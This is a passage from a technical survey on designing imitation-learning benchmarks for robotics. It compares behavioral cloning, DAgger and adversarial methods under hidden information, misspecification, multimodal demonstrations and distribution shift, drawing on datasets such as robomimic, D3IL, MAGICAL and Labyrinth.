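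Spencer and colleagues reply that this is ordinary covariate shift. In the experiments at issue, the learner observed every relevant variable, including the previous state and action, so there was no hidden common cause. With unlimited data that covered every situation, BC would learn the right rule. They argue that the learner relies on an input that predicts well in the recordings but badly in its own episodes because the data is limited or the model is misspecified. They accept that an unobserved cause would hurt BC even with unlimited data, but note that de Haan and colleagues' remedy needs further help from the expert, much as DAgger does.

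A designer can tell the two explanations apart by increasing the data and the network size. If the extra input then stops hurting performance, the task was realizable and the learner was short of data or capacity. If the damage persists, something is probably hidden from the learner. Spencer and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Wen and colleagues in which part of the state was hidden, yet BC with an autoencoder-style network earned about as much reward as DAgger on many tasks. A designer should therefore try more than one architecture before concluding that BC fails.

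### Hidden information

When part of the state is hidden, the learner may need its history. A robot that can't see how heavy its load is can infer the weight from the results of its last few movements. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies problems of this kind, where the hidden fact stays the same for a whole episode and the learner can gradually work it out.

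Their simplest example is a row of five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows the correct lever but sometimes pulls another by mistake. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is sometimes false. The learner sees the past pulls and signals.

BC goes wrong because the cloned policy treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is true 90% of the time. In the recordings, where every pull is the expert's, a pull of lever 3 multiplies the odds that lever 3 is correct, compared with any other lever, by 0.9/0.025, or 36. A "wrong" signal divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. When the cloned policy pulls lever 3 itself and gets a "wrong" signal, it applies both factors, and the odds rise fourfold. Each repeat raises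 them again, so the policy keeps pulling the same lever, which is correct in one episode out of five.

A learner trained on its own episodes doesn't count its own pulls as evidence. It drops the factor of 36 and soon moves on to another lever.

Small changes reverse the outcome for BC. If the signal is false only 1% of the time, a failure divides the odds by 99, which outweighs the factor of 36 from a pull. If the expert is wrong half the time, a pull multiplies the odds by only 4, so a failure outweighs it even with the original signal. The second case fits the three-regime theory, because an expert who makes more mistakes visits more of the histories that the learner will produce, which lowers C.

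Swamy and colleagues simulated 2,000 pulls over a grid of error rates, with 100 trials each, and found sharp boundaries between settings where BC matched the expert and those where it didn't. The interactive learner matched the expert everywhere except where the signal was false exactly half the time and so carried no information. Both learners applied the exact probability formulas, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of training a network. Swamy and colleagues also report that, on continuous control tasks with a hidden context, interactive methods used the history to identify the context, while BC did worse with the history than without it.

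The sharp boundaries are a reason for a benchmark to include several levels of difficulty. With only one level, a small change in signal quality could determine whether BC looks perfect or useless.

DAgger also fails if too much information is hidden. If the signal is false 50% of the time, no algorithm can do better than chance on the levers. The same is true if the hidden fact changes at every step and leaves no trace in later observations, because the learner's history then never helps. DAgger is also unlikely to find a good policy when the learner must search for the information, even though one exists. An expert that already knows which drawer holds a tool never opens the others, so its labels don't teach the learner to search. DAgger's low score would then wrongly suggest that the task is impossible.

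### Paths and bodies the learner cannot copy

A learner may also see everything and still be unable to do what the expert did. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but lacks the sense of touch to insert it as a person would.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning gives a discouraging result. For a horizon of T steps with two actions each, some problems have about 2^T states and up to 2^T candidate policies, none of them the expert's. In these problems, every algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies to get within a quarter of a point of the best one. At T = 30, that can be about a billion queries. This holds even if the algorithm can ask for the expert's value of any action or start a simulator in any state. Misspecification alone therefore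 doesn't make a benchmark fair, since some misspecified tasks are out of reach for every practical method.

The difficulty is more in the computation and interaction required than in the demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error grows only linearly with the horizon, but it has to compare every pair of policies, which is impossible when the policies are neural networks.

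For a practical method they need an extra condition. Let ε_Π be the largest improvement that the learner's policies miss, on average over the expert's states and under any candidate reward, compared with a free choice of action in each state. Their algorithm, GUITAR, then has a gap of at most

Tε_Π + T²ε_opt + T√(ln|R| / n)

where ε_opt is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of training rounds. The first term is linear in T if ε_Π stays below a constant. But ε_Π can be as large as T, and it would be hard to calculate for a simulated robot. The condition also ignores whether anyone can recover from a mistake, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out.

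The experiments compare three adversarial methods that differ mainly in where practice episodes begin. MM begins them at the normal start, FILTER in states from the demonstrations, and GUITAR in states from a second dataset, generated by a policy that the learner could execute.

In the hardest test, a four-legged robot has to cross a small maze. The expert took the upper corridor, but a barrier blocks that route for the learner, which has to take the lower one. The best possible reward falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Over ten seeds, GUITAR was the only one of the three methods that solved the maze.

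The result is less impressive than it sounds, because GUITAR's second dataset came from a policy that reinforcement learning had already trained to solve the blocked maze. One BC baseline used only the expert's data and the other used both datasets together. Cloning only the second dataset would have been a better baseline and might well have solved the task. The experimenters also gave the discriminator only the robot's position along one axis, which built in the assumption that the choice of corridor doesn't matter.

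The maze also shows a limit of the three regimes. The expert's route and the learner's share only the start and the goal, so C is infinite. A method with a simulator still succeeded because the second dataset made up for the missing coverage. DAgger would probably struggle here, since an expert trained in the open maze would keep directing the robot into the barrier.

A milder version ended each episode after 50 steps, which put the second half of the maze out of reach. GUITAR again learned faster than FILTER, but by a smaller margin.

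In another test, the learner had a different body from the expert. The Ant learner had larger leg segments (0.11 instead of 0.08) and joint ranges shifted by 10 degrees. The humanoid learner had one thigh enlarged by 50%, one foot by 33% and one lower arm by 29%, and the ranges of several joints were shifted. Each learner had 100,000 state–action pairs from an expert with the standard body. BC did poorly, and GUITAR learned faster than MM over five seeds. FILTER could not run because the new body cannot take up the old body's positions.

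The learner's body size is a convenient difficulty setting because a designer can increase it by 10% at a time. Changing it tests whether a method can achieve what the expert achieved when the expert's exact actions no longer work. DAgger is a doubtful upper bound on performance here, because the expert's labels were meant for a different body. A policy trained with the learner's own body, by reinforcement learning on the true reward, is a safer upper bound.

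### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, a task can be hard even if the learner sees everything and has a large network, and bounds that count wrong actions no longer help. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a learner that sees n exact values of a smooth function. It can get within about 1/n of the function on average, but its chance of predicting the exact value at a new point is zero. Counting wrong actions therefore gives ε = 1, and the T²ε bound guarantees nothing.

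A one-dimensional example shows why their lower bound, in which the learner doesn't know which of two systems it controls, is exponential. Let x be the distance from the expert's path, with

x_{t+1} = ±1.1 x_t + u_t

where the sign is fixed but unknown. If the policy is u = kx, each step multiplies the error by k + 1.1 or by k − 1.1, and for every k one of these is at least 1.1 in size. In the worse case, an error of 0.001 grows to at least 0.12 after 50 steps and nearly 14 after 100. A policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x does far better, because one of the two cancels the error exactly, whatever the sign. The form of the policy can therefore matter more than the learning algorithm.

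This small system is unstable when left alone, unlike the systems in the main theorem. For unstable systems with enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error can grow like 2^T, up to a cap, for every method that learns only from recordings of the expert, whatever form its policy takes.

BC's near-expert scores on 1,000-step locomotion tasks are consistent with these results. The theorem shows only that each learner of the given type fails on some system, and that system need not be Hopper or Walker2d. Where the theorem's factor of 1.05^T does apply, it is about 10²¹ at 1,000 steps, and no realistic training error would be small enough to compensate.

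BC's scores suggest that the cloned policy keeps these robots stable, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors then stay small. If a disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ per step, the total error is at most

K(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

times the training error, where K allows for temporary growth and L is how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the state. With K = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, that is a factor of 30 at any horizon.

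The demonstrations probably help too, since wide coverage of states keeps errors from accumulating. A running robot repeats its gait many times with small variations, so 25 full episodes should cover the states near that gait well. Some errors also don't lower the score. A clone that runs half a stride out of step with the expert has a large position error at every moment, but it covers the same distance and gets the same return.

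### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

Two common remedies for continuous actions help or hurt depending on the environment. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse both in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable when left alone, disturbances fade during each chunk, and a fairly short chunk keeps the total error within a constant factor of the training error at any horizon. In one simulation, policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all had a training error below one in a million, but the error of the single-action policy grew exponentially when it was deployed. Longer chunks prevented this.

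Zhang and colleagues also tested chunking on Tool Hang, a difficult robomimic task, with 100 demonstrations from a deterministic policy that saw the full state. This set-up rules out other explanations for chunking's benefit, such as hidden information or several styles of demonstration. Carrying out a few actions per prediction raised the success rate sharply, while predicting a long sequence and using only its first action helped much less. Very long chunks lowered success again, because a robot carrying out 32 actions at 20 per second goes 1.6 seconds without responding to new observations.

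Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, where the policy commands joint torques directly, with no low-level controller. A robomimic policy instead commands hand positions, which a fast low-level controller tracks while keeping the arm stable. A benchmark that uses only one of these interfaces could rank chunked policies first or last for reasons that have little to do with imitation. A benchmark should therefore state which interface it uses and preferably include both.

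The other remedy changes the demonstrations by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The data then include examples of the expert recovering from small disturbances. Half of the trajectories have no added noise, because a learner that sees only disturbed states can miss the expert's normal path.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 300-step episodes of HalfCheetah, with five trained policies per setting and 100 test episodes. With enough noise, BC did about as well as DAgger, even though all of BC's data was collected before training. Recording the noisy actions instead of the clean ones ruined performance. On the humanoid, noise worked reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies were bad and led the expert to label unhelpful states.

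Noise therefore affects the difficulty of the task: adding more, up to a point, improves coverage and makes the task easier for BC. The humanoid result is also a reason not to treat the score from one DAgger run as the best attainable.

### Turning one setting at a time

A designer can combine these findings in a simple search that raises one source of difficulty step by step, with everything else fixed, until BC fails and DAgger still succeeds. Both methods need the same network, the same inputs and careful tuning at every level of difficulty.

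Suppose a walking robot carries a hidden weight that stays the same throughout an episode, and the learner sees its last 20 observations. The scaled returns might look like this (invented numbers):

| Largest hidden weight | BC | DAgger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 kg | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 2 kg | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 4 kg | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 8 kg | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

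The 2 kg level is the most useful. A gap remains at 4 kg, but DAgger's 0.66 could be the limit of the task or a weakness of DAgger. Training a policy by reinforcement learning on the true reward, with the learner's network and inputs, would help show which. The same run at 8 kg would show whether the task is impossible or only too hard for DAgger.

To find out why the chosen difficulty level is hard, the designer should give behavioral cloning four times as many demonstrations. If its score rises from 0.62 to 0.90, the lower score was mostly due to a shortage of data, and the level tests how efficiently methods use demonstrations. If the score barely moves, the task is probably misspecified.

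The other check measures coverage by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from those the BC policy reaches, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a state probability D of being the expert's, the estimated ratio of the learner's density to the expert's is (1 − D)/D, so D = 0.02 means a ratio of 49. When the learner uses a history, the classifier should take it as input too. If the classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, the demonstrations barely cover the states the learner reaches, and a method without new expert labels has little information about how to act in them. Adding noise to some of the demonstrations may then bring the task back into the middle regime.

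The designer should fix the weight that sets the task's difficulty before testing any new method, because otherwise they could adjust it until their own method wins. Publishing versions with neighbouring weights as well lets others check whether a ranking at 2 kg still holds at 1 kg and 4 kg.

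## Choosing the demonstrators and fixing the data

The choice of demonstrator can affect benchmark scores more than the choice of method. For *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), experimenters scripted demonstrations of two simulated robot tasks, and every demonstration succeeded. In the grasping task, policies trained on 30 consistent demonstrations succeeded in 87.5% of trials, while policies trained on 30 demonstrations that varied in orientation or in timing succeeded in 2.5%.

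Suppose two laboratories had each written one of those scripts and tested the same method. Both experts succeed every time, so if a random policy always fails, one laboratory would report a scaled return of 0.875 and the other 0.025. Scaling corrects for how well an expert performs but not for how hard it is to copy. The same problem affects locomotion papers that train their own experts. Swamy and colleagues (2021), for instance, trained HalfCheetah and Ant experts for a million steps each. Another group could follow the same procedure and get an expert with a different gait.

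A shared expert policy removes this difference, and it can also label new states for DAgger. Two groups may still record different trajectories from it, which matters when a method trains on only one or five. A frozen dataset fixes the trajectories too, but it can't supply new labels. A benchmark with a trained expert can release both the policy and a dataset.

### Human and machine demonstrations

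A trained policy usually acts on the current observation alone, and its behavior stays the same over time. People pause, change their minds and act on plans that no sensor records. Suppose a person holds a peg still above a hole for nine steps and moves it at full speed on the tenth. The observation is the same at all ten steps, so a memoryless clone trained with squared error learns to move at a tenth of full speed.

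In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) made the standard comparison of human demonstrators and trained policies. They had people steer simulated robot arms with smartphones and released the recordings as robomimic. For most tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. A second set has 300, with 50 each from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. For the two easiest tasks, the researchers also recorded demonstrations by policies saved at intervals during reinforcement learning.

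The table gives success rates in percent for three of the six methods tested, averaged over three seeds. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a recurrent network, which retains information from recent observations. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning method, so it also uses recorded rewards.

| Task | Demonstrator | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can (move a can to a bin) | saved policies | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
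| Can | one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Can | six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| Square (fit a nut on a rod) | one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Square | six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |
| Transport (two arms pass a hammer) | one pair | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 |
| Transport | mixed pairs | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 |

BCQ ranks first of the three on the machine data and last on all the human data. But most of the saved policies that generated the machine data never succeeded, and the last few succeeded about 70–80% of the time. BC copies the failures along with the successes, while BCQ can use the rewards to tell them apart.

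A smaller test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. One operator recorded 100 successful placements of the can and 100 throws out of the workspace, from matching starting positions. BCQ had the rewards here too, but it scored 44.7% against 70.0% for BC-RNN. (It also had only 200 trajectories, compared with 3,900 in the machine data.)

Orsini and colleagues found a similar reversal among adversarial methods. With the correction for episode endings, the AIRL reward did best on demonstrations from trained policies, while the −log(1 − D) reward did best on human ones. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human data. The mismatch in episode length described earlier may also have contributed to the reversal.

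Machine demonstrations also differ from one another. In the *DiscoDemo* (2026) experiments, policies trained on data from a motion planner were fairly weak. Policies trained on data from reinforcement learning completed successful episodes faster, but their success rates were still limited.

Researchers still use robomimic. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) reports 174,614 recorded steps for the six-operator versions of Lift, Can and Square. This is evidently the same data, since the average lengths published in 2021 give 300 × (104 + 209 + 269), or 174,600 steps. Some of it no longer separates methods, because plain BC already scored 100% on Lift in 2021, and BC-RNN scored 100% on Can.

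### Two ways round a tree

The most often cited difficulty with human data is that people solve the same task in several ways. Swamy and colleagues simulated an operator who teaches a drone to fly through a forest and demonstrates a wide variety of evasive manoeuvres. If half the demonstrations turn 30 degrees left at a tree and half turn 30 degrees right, the average squared error is

always turn left: (0² + 60²)/2 = 1,800  
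fly straight ahead: (30² + 30²)/2 = 900

The loss is therefore lowest for the one heading that hits the tree. DAgger also crashed, because the expert's extra labels pointed both ways too, so DAgger trained with this loss is a poor estimate of the best achievable performance here.

DAeQuIL, the experimenters' own interactive method, flew much further into the forest, but they had given it a signal for an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading, so it could learn to swerve regardless of direction. A fairer comparison would have used DAgger with a policy that can represent two separate headings.

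Policies of that kind have become common in robotics. Flow models and diffusion policies start from random noise, so they can turn left on one run and right on the next. Many researchers credited their success to this ability, and results in robomimic seemed to support this. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced a mixture of several possible actions with a single predicted action, success on the six-operator data fell, with a relative drop of as much as 58% on Transport.

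Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, cast doubt on that explanation. They compared flow policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression came within 5% of the flow policies on all but a handful of tasks, and most of those exceptions need high precision. They also replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should make the policy fail if the samples go both ways round an obstacle. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, where an arm pushes a T-shaped block, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on robomimic's Tool Hang.

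In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) grouped similar states in the demonstrations and counted the clusters among the action sequences that followed. With sequences of 10 or 30 actions, the average count was between 1.00 and 1.07 for Push-T, LIBERO and Meta-World, and at most 1.23 for a kitchen task. A task with two options in 5% of its states would average only 1.05, so an average near one doesn't rule out an important choice. But regression did about as well as the generative policies on these tasks, so any such choices can't have mattered much.

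Demonstrations for a real surgical robot showed two ways to grasp tissue. Regression succeeded 0% of the time, while a generative policy that learned only one of them succeeded 85% of the time. A learner can therefore do the task without reproducing every demonstrated behaviour, provided it doesn't average them.

### A benchmark with counted behaviours

To test this ability, a benchmark's designer has to build in the variety deliberately. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) does this with D3IL, a set of five simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Avoiding has 24 routes past six obstacles, with four demonstrations of each. Aligning involves pushing a hollow box into place from the inside or the outside, with 500 demonstrations of each. Pushing has two blocks and two targets, which makes four behaviours, with 500 demonstrations of each. The other two tasks are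 sorting and stacking blocks in different orders.

Because the data is balanced, a perfect imitator would use every behaviour equally often. Jia and colleagues measure this with an entropy,

H = −Σ π(β) log_B π(β)

where π(β) is the share of the learner's episodes that show behaviour β, and B is the number of behaviours. A policy that always does the same thing gets 0, and one that uses all behaviours equally gets 1. In Pushing, a policy that uses two of the four equally gets 0.5. It could do that by always choosing one behaviour when a block starts on the left and another when it starts on the right, so there is also a conditional version, which averages the entropy over fixed starting states.

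The results below give the success rate and then the entropy, averaged over six seeds.

| Method | Avoiding | Aligning | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-GPT (predicts a single action) | 0.83 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.86 / 0 |
| BeT (chooses among action clusters) | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| VAE-ACT (random code, action chunks) | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.07 |
| DDPM-ACT (diffusion, action chunks) | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.86 |

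VAE-ACT has the highest success on Aligning and Pushing but hardly any variety, so ranking by success and ranking by variety would give different winners. On Avoiding, the standard deviation of BC-GPT's success over the six seeds is 0.408, which is what five perfect policies and one complete failure would give. Averaging didn't usually steer it into an obstacle, perhaps because a small drift to one side soon leads to states where the demonstrations agree.

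The sorting task shows how easily a designer can make a task too hard to tell methods apart. With six blocks and a list of their positions as input, no method's success rate exceeded 3%. With camera images as input, success rates ranged from 57% to 75%, and the differences between methods were visible again.

*TacMind* (2026), a benchmark for robots with a sense of touch, takes the opposite approach and deliberately uses demonstrations that are short, smooth and alike. This is sensible if the aim is to compare sensors or train a good policy, and *Hardware-as-Regularization* (2026) supports it. In that study, human operators used a control arm whose restoring forces made their movements more alike. Policies trained on recordings made with this arm succeeded about twice as often as policies trained on ordinary recordings, which were just as smooth. But consistent demonstrations also raise the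 BC floor, which leaves less room to compare imitation methods.

### Demonstrations from motion capture

Recordings of human movement are plentiful, but they come from a body unlike the robot's and contain no motor commands. LocoMuJoCo (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for whole-body control, uses them for nine humanoid robots and three models of the human skeleton. To convert them, the software fits an adjustable model of the human body to each robot once, then makes 15 marked sites on the robot follow the recorded movement as closely as its joints allow. The benchmark has its own motion-capture dataset for every humanoid, and it can convert two large public collections.

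This data suits methods that match states and can practise in the simulator, such as GAIL without actions. Ordinary BC can't use it because it contains no actions to copy. The demonstrator also never controlled the robot, so there is no expert return to set as 1 on the usual scale. LocoMuJoCo instead provides measures of distance from the recorded movement. A designer could get actions by training a policy to track the recordings and treating that policy as the expert. LocoMuJoCo includes a DAgger-style procedure of this kind, in which specialist policies teach one general student. LocoMuJoCo also has an option to end an episode when the robot strays from the recording, but this leaks part of the reward.

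### Noisy and faulty experts

A trained policy can act deterministically or sample its actions, and a dataset should record which it did. Foster and colleagues showed that BC has a better guarantee when the expert is deterministic. Pan and colleagues measured the practical effect by replacing human demonstrations with ones from a flow policy whose starting noise was always zero. The success rate of new flow policies fell from 0.78 to 0.72, while that of regression policies rose from 0.58 to 0.64. They emphasise that flow still did better when the expert was deterministic. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so a benchmark with a deterministic expert would make the two methods look much closer than one with human demonstrators would.

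Sampling the expert's actions can also lower its score. A clone that learns the average action removes this noise and may outperform the expert, which is one harmless cause of a scaled return above 1.

Faults are harder to deal with, because the designer has to decide whether the learner should copy them. It should if the aim is to reproduce a person's driving style. Most robot benchmarks score success, so they reward a learner for not copying a missed grasp, but they rarely penalise slowness. Robomimic's inexperienced operators took 357 steps on average to finish Square, and the experienced ones took 185, but a policy that copies either pace gets full marks if it finishes within the 500-step limit.

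The effect of poor demonstrations depends on the method. Mandlekar and colleagues started with 100 Square demonstrations from the two best operators and added 100 from the two worst. BC fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, while BC-RNN rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that even a small share of bad demonstrations can badly damage a pre-trained policy, and proposes ranking demonstrations by the frequencies in their movements and filtering out the worst. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead leave the data as it is. They assume that an unknown fraction of the demonstrations is optimal and train the discriminator without treating every demonstration as a good example. To compare such methods, a benchmark needs quality labels that only the evaluator can see.

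### Results at several dataset sizes

More data from the same source usually helps, but how much depends on the task. With a fifth of the robomimic data, BC-RNN reached 75–100% on Lift and Can, while performance on Square and Transport kept improving up to the full set. On D3IL's Aligning task, a diffusion method called BESO succeeded 43% of the time with a tenth of the 1,000 demonstrations. Methods built on plain feed-forward networks hardly worked with that little data.

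*RoboManipBaselines* (Murooka, Motoda and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, all from an experienced operator with a 3D mouse. For many combinations of policy and task, success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and it sometimes fell. Murooka, Motoda and colleagues suggest that larger sets contain more varied trajectories, which don't necessarily help.

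That is plausible, given how much variety hurt in the scripted experiment, but chance could produce the same pattern. On Murooka and colleagues' cable-routing task, a policy called ACT succeeded 73% of the time on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 32 points. If the spread is similar at another dataset size, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 20 points. Murooka and colleagues also urge caution because of the variation between seeds.

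A benchmark can separate the two explanations by holding the number of demonstrations fixed and changing how many operators they come from. In the ordinary comparison of dataset sizes, each smaller set should be a subset of the next larger one and have the same mix of operators. At the smallest sizes, several alternative draws are worth publishing, because one unusual demonstration out of five can change the result.

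### What to release

A dataset for comparing imitation methods should come with the following:

- **The expert's score.** This means the average return and its spread over many episodes, on the exact version of the environment that learners will use. For people, it should include the number of failed attempts that the collectors discarded, since otherwise every demonstrator appears to succeed 100% of the time.
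- **An expert that others can query.** For a trained policy, this is the network's weights, its input normalisation and whether it samples its actions. For human data, a policy trained on the recordings can stand in, but its own failures then lower the ceiling.
- **Complete trajectories.** Each needs its actions, the reason it ended, and an anonymous label for the operator and their skill. Anyone who wants thinned data can make it from these.
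- **An exact count.** The robomimic paper gives 200 demonstrations for the single-pair version of Transport in its main text and 300 in its appendix.
- **Fixed lists of training and held-out demonstrations.** The split should be by whole demonstration, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Mandlekar and colleagues trained on 90% of each robomimic dataset, but *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) describes a split of its own, with 80–90% for training.
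- **A rule for choosing the final policy.** Jia and colleagues tested the policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best success rate seen at any point in training, and found that choosing by held-out error instead gave policies 10% to 100% worse. Two papers could therefore use the same data, split and method and still publish very different scores.

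## Testing in conditions the demonstrations do not show

Holding out a tenth of the demonstrations separates test recordings from training recordings, but both come from the same scene, with the same objects in nearly the same places. The scored episodes usually start there too, so a policy can do well by reproducing the demonstrator's actions, even if it barely responds to its observations.

In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) scored about as well as the expert on MountainCar and Hopper by reusing its recorded actions, without training anything. On MountainCar, they recorded one expert episode with a return of −106.45 and replayed its actions, in order, in 100 other episodes. The average return was −104.87, above the usual threshold of −110 for solving the task. BC averaged −107.8 in Spencer and colleagues' experiments, which used a different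 expert, so a fixed list of actions did about as well as a trained network. On Hopper, Gavenski and Rodrigues found the recorded state closest to the current one and used the action the expert had taken there. This earned 3,530 points, against 3,536 for the expert.

Both procedures are easy enough to run that their scores can be reported beside the random policy's. If either scores close to the expert, the environment doesn't test whether a method can handle a new situation. In the benchmarks below, the designer changes the conditions on purpose. This is a different problem from covariate shift, which the learner causes by its own actions.

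### MAGICAL and changes made one at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses one fixed starting arrangement for all of a task's demonstrations, and each task also has a set of test variants with no demonstrations. A robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a square, two-dimensional workspace. The simplest of the eight tasks is driving into a coloured region, and the longest are sorting blocks by colour or by shape. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on the final state. Every episode of a task has the same length, so a learner cannot infer the goal from when an episode ends.

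Most variants change one aspect of the scene:

- **Jitter** shifts and turns the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- **Layout** places them at random.
- **Colour** and **Shape** reassign those properties.
- **Dynamics** slightly alters friction and motor strength.
- **CountPlus** changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
- **All** combines every change that suits the task.

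Toyer and colleagues trained BC and GAIL on ten human demonstrations per task, with five seeds, and ran each policy for 100 episodes per variant. The table shows scores averaged over the tasks. Unless otherwise noted, the policies received images centred on the robot.

| Method | Original | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, no image augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
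| BC, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, fixed view of the workspace | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Small shifts had little effect on scores, but random layouts lowered the scores of BC and GAIL by half a point each. Some policies hardly reacted to the scene. In a task where the robot must remove the one block that doesn't match its region, the agent drove along a similar forward arc wherever it started. When a block had an unfamiliar colour, agents sometimes froze or moved the wrong way.

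GAIL outscored BC in every column except Colour, where GAIL scored 0.27 and BC scored 0.39. The tasks differ so much in difficulty that the standard deviations are around 0.3, so these averages aren't enough to tell which method handles new colours better. A single combined test score would have hidden the difference on Colour.

The usual remedies helped only with small changes. Image augmentation, which trains the network on slightly shifted, rotated and recoloured copies of each image, raised BC's score from 0.37 to 0.56 on Jitter but only from 0.12 to 0.14 on Layout. Training on all eight tasks exposed the network to more colours, but BC's score on Colour fell.

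The camera view mattered more on Layout. With the robot-centred view, policies for the driving task learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then go forward, which works wherever the region is. With the fixed view, they often spun in place or got stuck in a corner. A benchmark should therefore prescribe the view, because otherwise differences between papers' results may come from the camera view instead of the method.

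Behavioral cloning scored only 0.64 on the original arrangement, although Toyer and colleagues had chosen tasks that existing methods should be able to solve there. Low scores on changed arrangements therefore partly reflect a failure to learn the task itself, so a benchmark should report both scores together.

### Mazes with a separate test set

Gavenski and Rodrigues' own environment, Labyrinth, allows a stricter separation of training, validation and test sets. It generates mazes and computes a fingerprint of each one's structure, so the same maze can't appear twice in one set or in two different sets. The learner sees a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Software can work out the best action in every position, so researchers can label states for DAgger and count the learner's wrong actions directly. Spencer and colleagues had asked for such a count in their third requirement.

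Methods that practise in the environment may do so only in the training mazes. Other benchmarks need the same rule, since a GAIL learner that practised in the test mazes would have seen the test conditions even if no demonstration came from those mazes.

The table gives success rates in percent on five-by-five mazes, with 100 mazes in each set. BCO and IUPE learn from observations without the expert's actions, and SQIL turns imitation into reinforcement learning with a simple fixed reward.

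| Method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 |
| BC, ten times as many training passes | 100 | 41 | 34 |
| BC, larger image network | 100 | 56 | 53 |

In the first tests, the six methods each solved between zero and five test mazes, a range too narrow to rank them. BC also failed in most of its own training mazes, a sign of inadequate training. With a larger network it solved 53% of the test mazes, so changing the network made far more difference than changing the method. The main experiments don't show how the other five methods would do with a larger network.

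Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that existing imitation methods struggle to generalise. The last row is better evidence for this than the first six, because the policy in that row solved every training maze but failed in almost half of the new ones. That result also leaves room for a better method to gain up to 47 points.

IUPE solved 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes. Such a gap can arise when experimenters choose the version of a policy that scores best on the validation set, so a third set is worth having.

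Mazes with different walls can still have the same solution. In these tests, the start was always in the lower-left corner and the goal in the upper-right. A five-by-five maze has only 70 possible routes between those corners that use just up and right moves, so some test mazes probably share a solution with one of the 100 training mazes. Labyrinth can also place the start and goal at random, which makes this less likely.

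### LIBERO and the changes that break it

LIBERO is the clearest example of the problem in robot manipulation, because papers on vision–language–action models usually report scores on it. Its four suites are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A typical instruction is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket.

Scores are now close to the maximum. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven models, including its own, that score between 96.7% and 97.5%. OpenVLA, from 2024, scored 76.5%.

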